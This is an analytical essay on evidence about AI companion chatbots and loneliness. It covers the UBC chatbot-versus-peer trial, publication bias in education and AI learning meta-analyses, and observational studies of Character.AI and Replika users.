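UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a 2026 paper by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and others at the University of British Columbia, who compared a chatbot with both a diary and a person. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. Another texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote one sentence about their day. All three groups used the messaging app Discord, answered a short daily survey, and completed a standard loneliness scale before the study and on day 15.

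Only the students who texted a person became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in this group and about 2% in each of the other two. Sam, the chatbot, reduced negative mood compared with journaling, so a trial that measured only mood would have favoured the chatbot.

Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, which takes more effort than writing one sentence in a diary. The extra time, attention and expectation should have helped the chatbot, which makes its failure to outperform the diary more informative. The study could still have missed a small benefit, because a simple comparison of the two groups' final scores would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3 SD if the groups were of equal size.

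The size of the peer's advantage over Sam is less certain. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not prove that the groups differ. For example, suppose one group improves by 0.25 SD and another by 0.10, each with a margin of error of 0.20. Only the first change is significant, but the difference between them is 0.15 with a margin of about 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the students with a human partner felt less isolated than the journaling group, a direct comparison between groups. The abstract of the thesis version of the study, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), describes the chatbot's benefits as "smaller" than the peer's. But neither the abstract nor the three news accounts give confidence intervals or a significance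 test comparing the chatbot with the peer.

The partners in the peer group also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the texting. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so Sam had less loneliness to reduce.

Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' messages, but the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li suspects that being able to care for someone else helps people feel less lonely. The researchers did not test this explanation experimentally, so other differences between Sam and the human partners could explain the result. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and Petrova reports that a third of the students with human partners had exchanged contact details by the end of the trial. If some of them became friends, the advantage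 of having a human partner could grow after the trial, and the two-week result would understate it.

### When there is no human partner

A defender of companions could reply that a friendly student is the wrong comparison for a housebound woman of 85 who can't sleep, because at three in the morning her alternative to Replika is the television or nothing. Dunn similarly notes that students have many opportunities to socialise and that companions might be more valuable to isolated people. A chatbot could be worth having for such a user even if a person would be better.

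This is a good reason not to treat the peer's success as a case against companions for everyone. But it doesn't explain why Sam did no better than a one-sentence diary, which the woman could also keep. Her results might differ from the students', but only a trial among people like her could establish that.

Whether a human partner is available depends partly on what institutions provide. The students in the peer group had no texting partner either until the researchers matched them. A university or health service choosing between a chatbot and a scheme that pairs lonely people needs to know how the two compare and what each costs. The housebound woman needs to know how the chatbot compares with her usual night alone. For a man who would otherwise have phoned his sister, the right comparison is that phone call.

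## Publication bias and developer-run studies in educational technology

A good control group can make a single trial fair, but readers see only the trials that someone decided to publish. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when that decision depends on a trial's results. It can make a product look effective even if every published trial was honest and well run. Researchers have a rare chance to measure this distortion for educational programmes, because two large funders of school trials publish every result.

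### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a companion app improves well-being by 0.05 SD, a very small benefit. Many research teams each test it on 400 people, giving the app to half of them. Each team's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.10 SD. By the usual convention, a positive result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.196 SD. That is nearly four times the true effect, so the roughly 7% of teams that get a significant positive result will all have overestimated the benefit by chance.

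If only those teams publish, the average published effect is:

0.05 + 0.10 × (0.137 ÷ 0.072) = 0.24 SD

Here 0.072 is the share of estimates that reach the threshold, and 0.137 is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The published benefit is almost five times the real one, though no one has faked or miscalculated anything. Another hundred published results would not correct the error, because they would also average about 0.24 SD and make the wrong figure look better established.

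Larger studies overestimate the effect less, because they have smaller chance errors and more of them reach significance. The table shows the same calculation for other study sizes, with the same true effect of 0.05 SD.

| People in each study | Standard error (SD) | Share with a significant benefit | Average of those results (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.24 |
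| 1,600 | 0.05 | 17% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 71% | 0.06 |

Selection is rarely this strict, but weaker selection still inflates the average published effect. Suppose 1,000 teams test the app on 400 people each, and journals publish all 72 studies that find a significant benefit but only one in five of the others. The 258 published studies would show an average benefit of 0.09 SD, nearly twice the true effect.

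Selection can also happen within a study. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless product has about a 22% chance of finding at least one significant benefit. If the team reports only that outcome, readers can't tell that it was the best of ten.

### Developers, small samples and home-made tests

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same programme in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of higher-quality evaluations of school programmes. It found that effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. At that ratio, a programme that raised scores by 0.10 SD in independent studies would raise them by 0.17 SD in studies the developer ran or paid for.

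The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an earlier draft of this analysis, which covered 96 independent and 73 developer studies of reading and maths programmes. The ratio in the draft was 1.8, but the exact figure is uncertain because only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds.

Comparing studies of the same programme rules out better products as an explanation for developers' better results. Better delivery could still explain them, since a developer may train teachers more carefully than an outsider would. But Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has to report to a government or foundation, whereas a company can, in Wolf's words, "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away".

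Developers also make choices that favour their products in the studies they do release. One study in the archive randomly assigned pupils to a programme and then excluded some from the results. Wolf does not think most developers are committing fraud, but rather that they believe in their products and want a study that makes those products look good.

Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises their finding that effects were about twice as large in small studies as in large ones, and about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished reports. In HuffPost's *Experiments*, Slavin gives average effects of 0.38 standard deviations for studies with up to 100 participants and 0.11 for those with at least 3,000.

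Effects were also about twice as large on tests that the researchers had written, which often closely match what the programme taught. Slavin and his colleague Nancy Madden have recommended that reviewers exclude tests of content that only the treatment group had studied, or at least report them separately.

Publication bias probably explains some of the gap between the larger effects reported in small studies and the smaller effects reported in large ones, but small studies may also give teachers more support. A researcher with 40 pupils can visit every classroom each week and help any teacher who is struggling, which would be impossible with 4,000. Educational researchers call this superrealisation. The small study's large effect would then be real, but only with a level of support that no school system could afford.

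In a 2018 conference paper, which the Best Evidence Encyclopedia summarises, Neitzel, Pellegrini and colleagues tested several explanations for the larger effects found in small studies. Small studies in the What Works Clearinghouse still had larger effects after the researchers accounted for study design, programme type and test type. They concluded that publication bias, stronger programmes, weaker methods and superrealisation might each contribute, but together did not explain the whole difference.

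### When funders publish everything

In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) gathered 141 randomised trials commissioned by the two funders that publish every result, the Education Endowment Foundation in Britain and a US government centre for evaluating education. Both funders hire independent evaluators and require them to register their measures and analyses in advance.

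Across 1.2 million pupils, the average effect was 0.06 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.08), and only 23% of the trials found a significant benefit. John Hattie's widely cited synthesis of more than 800 educational meta-analyses had put the average effect at 0.40 SD. The 0.06 SD result is more surprising because both funders try to choose promising programmes, and the British one requires applicants to provide evidence that their programme works.

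Publication bias explains only part of the gap. The commissioned trials also used independent tests and large, varied samples, both of which tend to produce smaller effects. The funder, the Education Endowment Foundation, notes in its reply, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, that its trials usually compare a programme with ordinary teaching, so a result of zero could mean that the two worked equally well.

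Even when every trial is published, individual results can be imprecise. The confidence intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average, and Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged that 40% of the trials could not show whether the programme worked.

### Looking for missing studies

Researchers looking for missing results often begin with a funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the true effect at the top, while small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If journals have rejected small studies with disappointing results, the bottom left of the funnel will be sparse. Among the 141 commissioned trials, the smaller ones included more of the extreme results in both directions, which is the pattern to expect without selection.

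Egger's test checks statistically whether a funnel plot is lopsided. Another method, trim-and-fill, looks for extreme studies that have no counterpart on the other side of the funnel. It adds a mirror image of each one to stand in for a missing study, then recalculates the average. The two methods disagreed in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), which examined three kinds of effect that language models have on students. For two of them, Egger's test found clear asymmetry, but trim-and-fill estimated that no studies were missing.

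A funnel plot can be asymmetric for reasons other than publication bias. If small studies had larger effects because they delivered more intensive programmes, the plot would look much the same even if every study had been published. Correcting for publication bias would then remove a real difference. The lower estimate might still be closer to the effect of a programme at scale, even though the correction assumed the wrong cause.

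A selection model uses more information than the shape of the funnel to estimate how likely non-significant results are to be published compared with significant ones. If a literature has many results just past the significance threshold and few just short of it, selection is a likely reason, because a programme's true effect would not produce a gap at that exact point. In the example of 1,000 teams, a model that correctly inferred that only one in five non-significant results had been published would in effect count each published one five times. The average would then fall from 0.09 SD to the true 0.05.

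The method has little data to use if almost no non-significant results have been published. It also depends on assumptions about how journals and researchers select results. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes the resulting "Catch-22", in which analysts need to know how much bias there is to choose the right correction, but need the correction to estimate the bias. The paper's solution, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, runs many models and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. This avoids relying on one set of assumptions, but the answer could still be wrong if none of the models resembles how results were actually selected.

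### ChatGPT's large effects on learning

Several recent meta-analyses report that generative AI improves learning by far more than the 0.06 SD average of the commissioned trials. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 studies of ChatGPT and found an average benefit of 0.70 SD. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 and found 0.87 SD. *ChatGPT’s impact on student learning outcomes* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 35 and found 0.67 SD. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (Yeo and Lansford, 2025) included other kinds of AI and reported a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, or about 1.25 SD if the groups were equal in size.

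Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked whether the ChatGPT and control groups in the studies behind the first two figures had comparable teaching, equal practice for the test and equal time to learn. Only 6 of the 63 comparisons in the analysis by Deng and colleagues and 3 of the 46 in Wang and Fan's clearly met all three conditions. Most of the others may have met them too, but many papers described their lessons too vaguely to tell. In about 60% of the comparisons in each analysis, Lawson and colleagues could not determine whether both groups had spent the same time learning.

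One of the studies made a fair comparison by having ChatGPT teach a topic in image processing through dialogue while a trained human teacher did the same with the control group. More often, when the teaching clearly differed, the ChatGPT group received help or feedback that the control group did not. In seven of the comparisons from Deng and colleagues and eight of Wang and Fan's, students in the ChatGPT group could use it during the final test. One of these studies asked students to translate a text, and only the control group had to do so unaided. Such a test measures what ChatGPT can do rather than what students learned, and correcting for publication bias would not fix that.

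Wang and Fan's analysis had further problems. Lawson and colleagues found that its 51 articles included a duplicate, a retracted article, a study that did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and another meta-analysis. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reports many mistakes in data extraction. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's article in April 2026, almost a year after publishing it, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". By then, according to the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, other papers had cited it hundreds of times.

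František Bartoš and colleagues had published a re-analysis of Wang and Fan's data six days after the original. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reports that the effects shrank greatly after correction and that the evidence of benefit disappeared. They then applied the same approach to 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The corrected average effect was 0.20 SD, about a third of the uncorrected average, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32.

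The results also varied widely between studies. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −1.52 and 1.91 SD, so even a correct average would be little help in predicting a particular product's effect.

Not every review has found publication bias. In *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) maintain a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, which they update every two months. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 learners, estimates a benefit of 0.52 SD, and finds no evidence of publication bias. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) also found none in studies of programming, but it reports a much smaller benefit.

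| Meta-analysis | Average effect (SD) | Test or correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 0.87 | Evidence of benefit disappeared after correction |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.67 | No significant bias found |
| *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* | About 0.6 | Fell to 0.20 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 0.52 | Fell to 0.50, interval 0.00 to 0.72 |
| *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* | 0.06 to 0.21, depending on which study is left out | No bias found |

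The mathematics result is the strongest reason not to dismiss all the reported gains. Strohmaier and colleagues required a control group without generative AI and excluded studies whose data they could not trust. They found no evidence of publication bias, but their corrected interval extends down to zero, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The studies also varied in design. The 12 that randomly assigned individual students had an average effect of 0.35 SD, although the evidence that design made a difference was inconclusive.

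Most of these studies can't show whether the gains lasted, because only three of the 37 mathematics studies included a delayed test. The estimated effect was 0.39 SD for one hour of teaching with AI, and it rose by 0.14 SD for each doubling of the hours. Longer use might help more, but the short and long studies also had different researchers, pupils and lessons. The increase also doesn't show whether gains fade after teaching ends, because researchers can test pupils on the last day of a 16-hour course.

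### Selection in companion research

Companion trials have some of the same features. Many are small, developers took part in several, and researchers measured many outcomes. These features make publication bias possible, but they are not evidence that it has happened. A funnel plot would not help much, because it usually needs at least ten comparable studies. The main companion trials differ in length, product and control group, so their results could differ for many reasons besides publication bias.

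Null results do get published. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, and the British Columbia researchers found that a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary. OpenAI staff helped write the paper by Fang and colleagues, which found no significant difference in loneliness or dependence between people using different versions of ChatGPT.

That last null result offers limited reassurance, because a company that sells all the versions has little reason to hide a finding that they had similar effects. A developer's willingness to publish results that reflect badly on its product would be a better test. The Google DeepMind trial comes closer to meeting it, because its researchers reported that some participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice. But neither example shows how many unfavourable results companies have withheld,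 since readers see only those that are released.

Staff from the developer helped to run the Flourish trial, which creates a risk of bias, but they registered the hypotheses in advance, which is a partial safeguard. There is no good reason to think that the 1.7 ratio from school programmes also holds for companion apps, or that an average ratio applies to a single trial, so dividing the trial's 0.33 SD gain in positive mood by 1.7, to get 0.19 SD, would not be justified.

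Selection can also favour bad news. Suppose companions have no effect, and 1,000 teams test them on 400 people each. By chance, about 25 teams will find a significant benefit, averaging 0.23 SD, and about 25 will find a significant harm of the same size. If companies promote the first group and newspapers report the second, people will hear that companions help some users and harm others. The 50 results would correctly average about zero, even though each one would be wrong. Egger's test would not detect the problem, because the funnel plot would be symmetrical, with the results near zero missing.

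Striking results seem to attract more attention, whether they are alarming or favourable. Newspapers covered the correlation between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness far more dramatically than the evidence justified. The exaggeration was favourable in the case of Wang and Fan's paper, and Strohmaier and colleagues note that the critical re-analysis received only a fraction of the attention. Two cases can't establish which bias is stronger. Whether a companion study is alarming or flattering, a sceptical reader should ask how many outcomes the researchers measured and whether they would have published the opposite result.

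### Making results visible

The most direct remedy for publication bias is the registered report. Reviewers judge the research question and methods before data collection begins, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. A trial showing that an AI companion had no effect on loneliness would then be as publishable as one showing a large reduction.

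Ordinary preregistration, which Wolf and colleagues recommend, is easier to arrange but weaker. Researchers post their plan publicly, so readers can see whether they later switch to a more flattering outcome. But a company can register a trial and never report it. Registries would need to require results by a fixed date, or at least list the trials that are overdue.

Some educators object that trials need room to adapt when something goes wrong in a classroom. Researchers studying AI companions face a similar problem, because a company may replace the underlying model halfway through a study. A registered plan can allow for this if the researchers record each change, its date and the reason for it before they look at the results.

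Researchers should also report every outcome at every time point. A trial with six outcomes and four surveys produces 24 comparisons, and a company could accurately report an improvement in mood at week 2 while omitting the other 23. A complete table would show readers whether loneliness also improved and whether the better mood lasted until week 4. The table should include people who dropped out if the researchers could still contact them.

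Published trials are only part of the evidence, because companies can compare versions of an app on far more users than any university could recruit. They can also see who returns each night, who pays and who deletes the app. If a company gives outsiders only the data it selects, it still controls what they can study and what they can find. Independent access means researchers choose what to study and the company cannot block publication. Conversations with companions are often intimate, so the company has a legitimate reason not to hand them over. To protect users' privacy, researchers could write the analysis, run it on the company's systems and take away only totals that identify no one.

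In education, technology companies are already producing their own evidence. In an article published by the National Education Policy Center, Ben Williamson reports that Google is running randomised trials of its AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Britain, and that OpenAI has developed tools to measure what students learn from ChatGPT's study mode. He fears that such companies will become the main source of trusted evidence because academic research has been so poor. Their trials could be very good, since they have the money and the users. The British funder of school trials spends about £500,000 on each one, which a large AI company could afford. A company would find it harder to accept the funder's rule that someone else analyses the data and publishes whatever they find.

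## What year-long observational studies of AI companions can show

Randomised trials of AI companions end after a few weeks, so most of the evidence about a year of use comes from observational studies, in which researchers follow people who choose for themselves whether to use one. A year is long enough for some slow effects to appear. But following users for longer mainly gives a better record of how their lives went, and still doesn't show how those lives would have gone without the chatbot.

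### Why following people for longer does not reveal the cause

Lonely people have a reason to download an AI companion, so users may be lonelier than non-users even if the app helps them. Researchers call this reverse causation because loneliness, the supposed outcome, leads to use, the supposed cause. Users may also differ from non-users in health, shyness or free time, which researchers call self-selection. And a change in circumstances, such as losing a job, can make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat with a companion.

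Users also leave, sometimes for opposite reasons. Suppose 1,000 people with loneliness scores of 50 start using a companion. A year later, 300 have made friends and score 35, 200 have become more isolated and score 65, and 500 still score 50. The average for everyone who started is 48.5. If the 300 who made friends delete the app, the remaining users average 54.3, and the product looks harmful. If the 200 who became more isolated delete it instead, the remaining users average 44.4, and it looks very helpful.

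### How a cross-lagged analysis works

Researchers who survey the same people several times can check whether use comes before loneliness or loneliness before use. A cross-lagged analysis does this with two equations:

later loneliness = a × loneliness now + b × use now

later use = c × use now + d × loneliness now

Both b and d can be positive at once. If b is positive, then among people who are equally lonely now, heavier chatbot users tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If d is positive, then among people who use chatbots equally now, the lonelier ones tend to use them more later.

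People with the same loneliness score today may differ in how lonely they usually are. Suppose Tom has been lonely for years, while Raj is usually content but has had a bad month, and both score 60 on a loneliness scale. Tom uses a chatbot more than Raj does because he is usually lonely. By the next survey, Raj is back to 40 and Tom is still at 60. The heavier user has ended up lonelier, although the chatbot did not affect either man's loneliness. Researchers could mistake this lasting difference between the two men for a change in one of them.

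This error can be large. Suppose chatbots have no effect, loneliness scores at two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, and use has a correlation of 0.3 with both scores because habitually lonely people chat more. Measured in standard deviations, the estimate would be:

b = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = 0.10

If use is as stable as loneliness, d also comes out at 0.10, and the analysis would seem to show a vicious circle that doesn't exist.

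Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people with themselves, testing whether someone who chats more than usual is lonelier than usual at the next survey. This rules out the influence of fixed traits such as shyness, but not of events such as a job loss, which can change both use and loneliness.

### Four surveys over twelve months

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) looked for effects of social chatbot use on loneliness and of loneliness on social chatbot use. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of the study's four surveys, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use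 included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they measured it with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, increased use predicted greater isolation four months later, and greater isolation predicted more use. With a broader measure of social connection, weaker connection still predicted more use, but use did not significantly predict weaker connection.

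The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so it may have changed too slowly to show a small effect within four months. But testing two measures also makes it more likely that one result is significant by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution in drawing strong conclusions.

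The researchers also asked about major life events, including moves, break-ups, new relationships and parenthood. According to Hedrih, these events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. Illness or a friendship that slowly ended could still explain them. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in the two directions were small and similar in size, and cautioned against calling them a "spiral" because other things may have been changing in people's lives. However, The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) gave "a pretty clear no" as the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely.

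### A year on Character.AI

Folk and Dunn's participants came from the general population, and most did not use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people who already used Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters such as film heroes, mentors and romantic partners. They surveyed 1,182 American users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

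Most of the missing people had left Prolific, the website used for recruitment. Of the roughly 480 who were still active there, more than 90% took part again. But people with lower well-being and less intensive use at the start were more likely to return, which makes simple averages misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. Some of this drop could be a real decline, but the people who returned were also less happy to begin with.

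Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for these differences and measured three aspects of use: intensity (time spent chatting and how far the chatbot had become part of daily life), companionship (treating the chatbot as a friend or partner), and self-disclosure (willingness to tell it personal things). They then estimated a direct link between use at the start and well-being a year later, and an indirect link that ran through use a year later.

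The indirect link is the product of two associations. People who were one standard deviation (SD) above average in intensity at the start were 0.42 SD above average a year later. Each extra SD of intensity at that point was associated with 0.08 SD lower well-being, after accounting for well-being at the start. Multiplying 0.42 by −0.08 gives −0.03.

| Measure of use | Direct link with later well-being (SD) | Indirect link through later use (SD) |
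|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from survey options | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 |

These differences are very small. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations (SD) would move an average user from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th. For comparison, a difference of 1 SD in well-being at the start was associated with a difference of 0.75 SD a year later.

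The second step of the indirect link is also weak evidence of causation, because the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who became depressed in the eleventh month and then began chatting every night would contribute to the −0.08 even if the chatting did no harm. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier can't remove the effect of depression that began after that.

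Zhang and colleagues tested whether the timing mattered by simulating use between the two surveys, mixing people's earlier and later answers. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answers. This pattern would appear if recent unhappiness led people to chat, but also if recent chatting harmed them.

### Whether chatbots displaced people

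According to the paper's subtitle, AI companionship predicts lower well-being "Through Lower Human Interaction". At follow-up, people who used Character.AI one standard deviation (SD) more intensively spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and people who spent one SD more time with others in person had 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these gives an indirect link of −0.02.

This fits displacement and other explanations equally well. Someone whose friends have moved away might chat more with an AI companion because their evenings are empty. The researchers asked about in-person social time only at follow-up, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Because they measured use, contact and well-being in the same survey, they also couldn't establish which came first.

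Zhang and colleagues also write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links between use and well-being, but their figures do not support this. After they adjusted for contact, the remaining link for intensity was −0.06, compared with −0.02 through contact. Contact therefore accounted for between a quarter and a third of the total. The −0.06 was no longer statistically significant, but that does not show that the remaining link was zero.

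The study is more informative about how use develops. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described them in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start used it more for companionship later. But 108 of those who returned to the study had quit using chatbots, so a survey of current users alone would miss them.

### Small social networks and self-disclosure

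The same team had earlier looked more closely at differences between users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users that *Nature Human Behaviour* later published. The team recruited these users in the same way as those in the year-long study, and the two groups probably overlap, so the papers should not count as two independent findings.

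People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. People who used chatbots this way scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point well-being scale when the analysis accounted for how intensively they used chatbots, and 0.22 points lower when it accounted for the size of their social networks instead. Because the estimate depends so much on which background measures are included, it could change again if researchers added one they had not collected, such as a history of depression.

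The gap was about the same for people with small and large networks, so the survey gives no sign that companionship makes up for a lack of friends. Zhang and colleagues conclude there is no meaningful difference, but the confidence interval (−0.14 to 0.28) is fairly wide.

The results for intensity were more favourable. Among people with average-sized networks, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being about 0.25 points higher. The difference was about 0.36 points for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and about 0.14 points for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human friendship, but the results could also mean that chatbots help most when people have few friends.

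Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being. People with small networks had lower well-being overall, but among them heavier users scored higher than lighter ones. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, heavier and lighter users scored about the same. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Such favourable correlations can't establish a benefit, since cheerful people may simply enjoy chatting more.

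Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those more willing to confide in them had lower well-being, by about 0.30 points for each standard deviation of willingness. Among other users, those more willing to confide had slightly higher well-being. The difference between the two groups was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions.

Confiding in a chatbot may not have caused users' unhappiness, since people in distress have more painful things to confide. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that responds badly could still make users' distress worse, and a one-time survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

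### Replika users' posts before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts instead of asking people how they felt. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", then collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

Three comparison groups posted in forums about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or general subjects such as films. To make the groups more alike, a statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from their earlier activity, vocabulary and expressions of distress. The researchers compared people with similar estimates, a method called propensity score matching. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. They then calculated:

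relative change = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

This calculation, a difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over time. It doesn't remove the effect of other events in users' lives around the time they join the forum. A man whose wife dies in March and who joins in April would have written eleven months of ordinary posts and then a year of grieving ones even if he had never used Replika.

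The researchers used software to recognise posts resembling those in forums about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The share of posts with lonely language rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the three comparison groups. The share with suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points.

However, the Replika users' own use of lonely language barely changed. Most of the relative rise came from a fall in the comparison groups. Regression to the mean could have contributed to that fall if the comparison users who best matched lonely Replika users had been having an unusually bad year. Suicidal language did increase among the Replika users, so that result is more worrying.

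The starting date is also a problem because it marks a person's first post in a Replika forum, not their first chat, and some people may have used the app for months before posting. Replika once abruptly removed erotic role-play, which distressed many users and gave them a reason to visit a forum. Forum posts are also likely to mention loneliness and relationships, and they can appear only in the second year because the first one marks its start.

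### What language reveals about health

The software classified about 90% of test posts correctly, but if few posts express loneliness, most of the posts it flags could be false positives. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 posts express loneliness. Software that is right 90% of the time would flag 9 of them, along with 99 of the other 990. A change of half a percentage point in the share of posts flagged could therefore reflect a change in what people write about as easily as a change in how they feel.

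Even a correct classification of a post is not a diagnosis of the person who wrote it. Someone who writes more about grief may be getting worse, or may have finally begun to talk about it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that companions may help people express difficult emotions, and they warn against using such measures to judge individuals. A rise in suicidal language still deserves investigation, because ignoring a real harm would have such serious consequences.

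The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users and heard accounts of chatbots both replacing friends and helping users talk to them. One user no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Another practised with a chatbot before talking to a friend with whom conversation kept drying up. Interviews can't show how common either experience is.

Aalto University's article *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the project as one of the first "causal, long-term examinations" of companions, but the paper acknowledges that the study is observational and cannot establish true causality. Researcher Talayeh Aledavood says in the article that "over time, people stop reaching out", although the Reddit data do not measure offline contact.

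### How much a hidden cause could explain

These studies agree most on who seeks companionship from chatbots. Weaker social connection predicted later use in Folk and Dunn's surveys, and people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship. Evidence from this field therefore supports the objection that users self-select.

The evidence that use later makes people worse off is weaker. The results often suggest that it does, and they are consistent with the withdrawal experiment, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely. But more intense Character.AI use was associated with higher well-being in the one-time survey and lower well-being in the year-long study, which accounted for earlier well-being. Self-selection could bias several studies in the same direction, so their agreement is not strong evidence of harm.

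A modest hidden cause would be enough to produce the links in the year-long study. The false link it creates is roughly:

false link = effect on use × effect on well-being

If a one-standard-deviation (SD) increase in some hardship raised chatbot use by 0.20 SD and lowered well-being by 0.40 SD, hardship alone would create an association of −0.08 SD between use and well-being. This is as large as the entire association between intensity of use and well-being at follow-up.

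Hidden causes can also make companions look better than they are. People who download one because they have decided to do something about their loneliness may also join a club, and any improvement may come from the club.

Small average effects don't rule out large effects on some people. If one user in ten lost 0.50 SD of well-being and the other nine each gained 0.02 SD, average well-being would fall by about 0.03 SD, the same size as the indirect link for intensity on Character.AI.

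## Study designs that could identify long-run effects

To rule out hidden causes, researchers need differences in companion use that arise for reasons unrelated to people's own lives. Random assignment is the best way to create them, though a company's release schedule or a sudden shutdown may come close. The designs below can measure different long-run effects: those during continued use, those that remain after someone stops, or those of the whole episode on a person's life.

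| Design | Who gets what | What it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning new users | Chance gives some non-users a companion and others a different activity | All three questions, if the groups stay apart | Users quit and controls start |
| Encouraging use | Chance gives some people an offer, and everyone chooses freely | All three, for people the offer persuades | The offer may change use only slightly |
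| Withdrawing existing users | Chance tells some users to stop | What changes when an established user stops, which is only part of the first two questions | Stopping does not undo earlier use |
| Shutdown or feature removal | Every user loses the product at once | What follows a forced ending, a special case of the second question | Grief, and no obvious comparison group |
| Staggered release | Some places get the product before others | The effect during use, across a community | Early and late places may differ |
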